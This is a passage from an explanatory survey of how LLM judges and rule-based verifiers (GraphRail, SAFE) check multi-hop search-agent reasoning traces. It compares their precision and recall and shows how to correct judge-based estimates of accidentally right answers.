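Judging is harder when a verdict depends on several documents. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) constructed answers that cite several sources. Their judges had to decide, among other things, whether the sources were independent and whether the answer dealt with conflicts between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed the intended verdict for 1,718 answers, and two other leading models then checked them. Human experts still rejected 332 of these answers (19%) because they disagreed with the verdict.

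### GraphRail

GraphRail, the system that Jeon and colleagues built for search agents, doesn't ask a language model for a verdict. A language model only extracts facts, and fixed rules compare them:

1. The model turns the question, the retrieved passages and each reasoning step into triples. The question in the running example becomes (*The Tin Orchard*, author, X), (X, employer, Y) and (Y, founding city, Z), where the letters stand for unknown entities.
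2. For each question triple, the system finds the three most similar triples from the passages, and does the same for the reasoning.
3. It compares each candidate with the question triple field by field, ignoring unknown fields. The candidate's score is that of its weakest matching field, and the best candidate counts as a match if it scores at least 0.60.
4. When a match fills in an unknown, such as Mara Ellin for X, the system uses that name in the other question triples.

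Scoring by the weakest field prevents a shared name from hiding a wrong relation. P4 gives the triple (Mara Ellin, studied, alpine mosses). Suppose its similarity to (Mara Ellin, employer, Y) is 1.0 for the name and 0.2 for the relation. The weakest field scores 0.2, so the system rejects the match, whereas the average of 0.6 would have been just high enough to accept it. But if P4 also named the botanist's employer, that triple would match perfectly, because the rule can't distinguish two people with the same name.

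The system then assigns each question triple one of six states. For Ellin's employer, they would arise as follows:

| State | Passages retrieved | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | P2 | Names a different employer |
| Unsupported | Not P2 | Names an employer (trace A) |
| Grounded | P2 | Names Hartwell Instruments (trace B) |
| Unused | P2 | Doesn't address her employer |
| Open | Not P2 | Addresses her employer without naming one |
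| Missing | Not P2 | Doesn't address her employer |

The system also checks other factual claims in the reasoning against the passages retrieved up to that point. It marks a finished trace as flawed if any claim is unsupported or conflicts with the passages, or if a question triple is missing at the end. Trace A would fail, and Trace B would pass unless the extractor turned "Bristol" into a claim about the founding city.

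Jeon and colleagues compared GraphRail with three models that give a verdict directly, on the traces that people had classified in the Search-R1 audit. Precision is the share of flagged traces that were flawed, and recall is the share of flawed traces that the verifier flagged. The results below are for HotpotQA, where 274 of 500 traces were flawed. The last row and the last two columns are calculated from the paper's percentages.

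| Verifier | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 | Flawed traces caught (of 274) | Sound traces flagged (of 226) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRail, 4B version | 58.1 | 96.0 | 72.4 | 263 | 190 |
| IBM Granite 8B | 73.9 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 173 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.8 | 56.2 | 67.0 | 154 | 32 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 66.5 | 60.9 | 63.6 | 167 | 84 |
| Flagging every trace | 54.8 | 100 | 70.8 | 274 | 226 |

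GraphRail misses very few flawed traces, but it also flags 84% of the sound ones. Its F1 is barely higher than it would be if it flagged every trace. GPT-4.1-mini misses almost half of the flawed traces but is better at separating flawed traces from sound ones, with a balanced accuracy of 71% compared with 56% for GraphRail.

The paper prefers a score called F6, which weights recall much more heavily:

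F6 = 37PR / (36P + R)

GraphRail scores 94.3 on this measure and GPT-4.1-mini 56.7, but flagging every trace would score 97.8. GraphRail's results vary less between repeated runs than those of the two other local models, but this consistency doesn't make it accurate. It could still be useful for a first pass where a missed error would be serious and people will review whatever it flags, but on HotpotQA they would have to review 91% of the traces.

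### Checking steps while the model reasons

A verifier can also intervene before a bad step affects the next one. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to check each step against the supplied passages as soon as another model writes it. The verifier looks for four kinds of error: a broken or circular chain, an entity or relation that the passages don't support, a wrong relation between entities, and a wrong final answer. If it finds one, it explains the problem and suggests a correction, and the other model can retry up to three times.

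Across five models and three multi-hop datasets, average accuracy rose from 76.7% without checking to 85.6% with the verifier. When the models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell slightly, to 75.2%.

These gains don't show how accurately the verifier detects errors, because it may also be doing part of the reasoning. Kwon and colleagues tested the explanations and suggested corrections separately on three of the models. Corrections alone worked almost as well as the full feedback, while explanations alone helped less. All five models also ended up with accuracies between 84% and 86%, even though they had started between 67% and 81%.

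In a smaller test, Kwon and colleagues removed one gold passage from every question and trained the verifier to write a search query when evidence was missing. Accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it. Because every question lacked a passage, the test can't show whether the verifier would also search when no evidence was missing.

The training data needed checking too. An automatic pipeline rejected 14% of MuSiQue's validation questions, 3% of HotpotQA's and 7% of 2WikiMultiHopQA's because it found no supported path to the answer. The human screeners in the study by Chu and colleagues applied a stricter standard and rejected more than half of their MuSiQue sample.

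### How a judge changes the share of accidental answers

The HotpotQA audit makes it possible to work out what a flawed judge does to an estimate. According to the human labels, 55 of Search-R1's 281 right answers (19.6%) were accidental. Since every sound trace ended in a right answer, every false alarm in the table above concerns a right answer. Suppose also that each verifier catches flawed traces at its usual rate when the answer is right:

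| | GPT-4.1-mini | GraphRail, 4B version |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental answers caught | 0.562 × 55 ≈ 31 | 0.960 × 55 ≈ 53 |
| Sound right answers flagged | 32 | 190 |
| Estimated accidental share | 63 / 281 = 22.4% | 243 / 281 = 86.5% |
| Share according to people | 19.6% | 19.6% |

GPT-4.1-mini's estimate is close to the human figure only because its errors nearly cancel out. It misses 24 accidental answers and wrongly flags 32 sound ones. About half of its flags are wrong, so it would not reliably identify which answers to distrust.

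The judge's precision is only about 49% here, compared with the published 82.8%, because flawed traces are rarer among right answers than among all answers. Precision measured on one set of traces therefore can't be applied to another. The flagged share equals the share of traces that are truly flawed × recall / precision, so using the published precision would give 19.6% × 0.562 / 0.828 = 13.3%, well below the 22.4% that the judge would flag.

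It is safer to use two rates that don't automatically change with the share of flawed traces. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true share of flawed traces, p is the share that the judge flags, q₁ is its recall, and q₀ is the share of sound traces that it leaves unflagged. Solving for θ gives a correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

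θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For GPT-4.1-mini, q₀ is 194/226 = 0.858, so θ = (0.224 + 0.858 − 1) / (0.858 + 0.562 − 1) ≈ 0.195, which matches the human figure apart from rounding. The correction also works on GraphRail's estimate, but the denominator there is only about 0.12, so a one-point error in the flagged share would move the corrected share by about 8 points, compared with 2.4 points for GPT-4.1-mini. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this denominator is small.

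The same paper notes that reusing the two rates for another model assumes that the judge behaves the same way on that model's output. This assumption failed in the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge flagged 6.1% of the fine-tuned models' traces as unsound, while people found 9.7%. Correcting the judge's figure with the rates from the untrained models lowered it to 3.2%, even further from the human figure. To correct a judge's estimate, researchers therefore need human labels for a sample of the traces they are studying.
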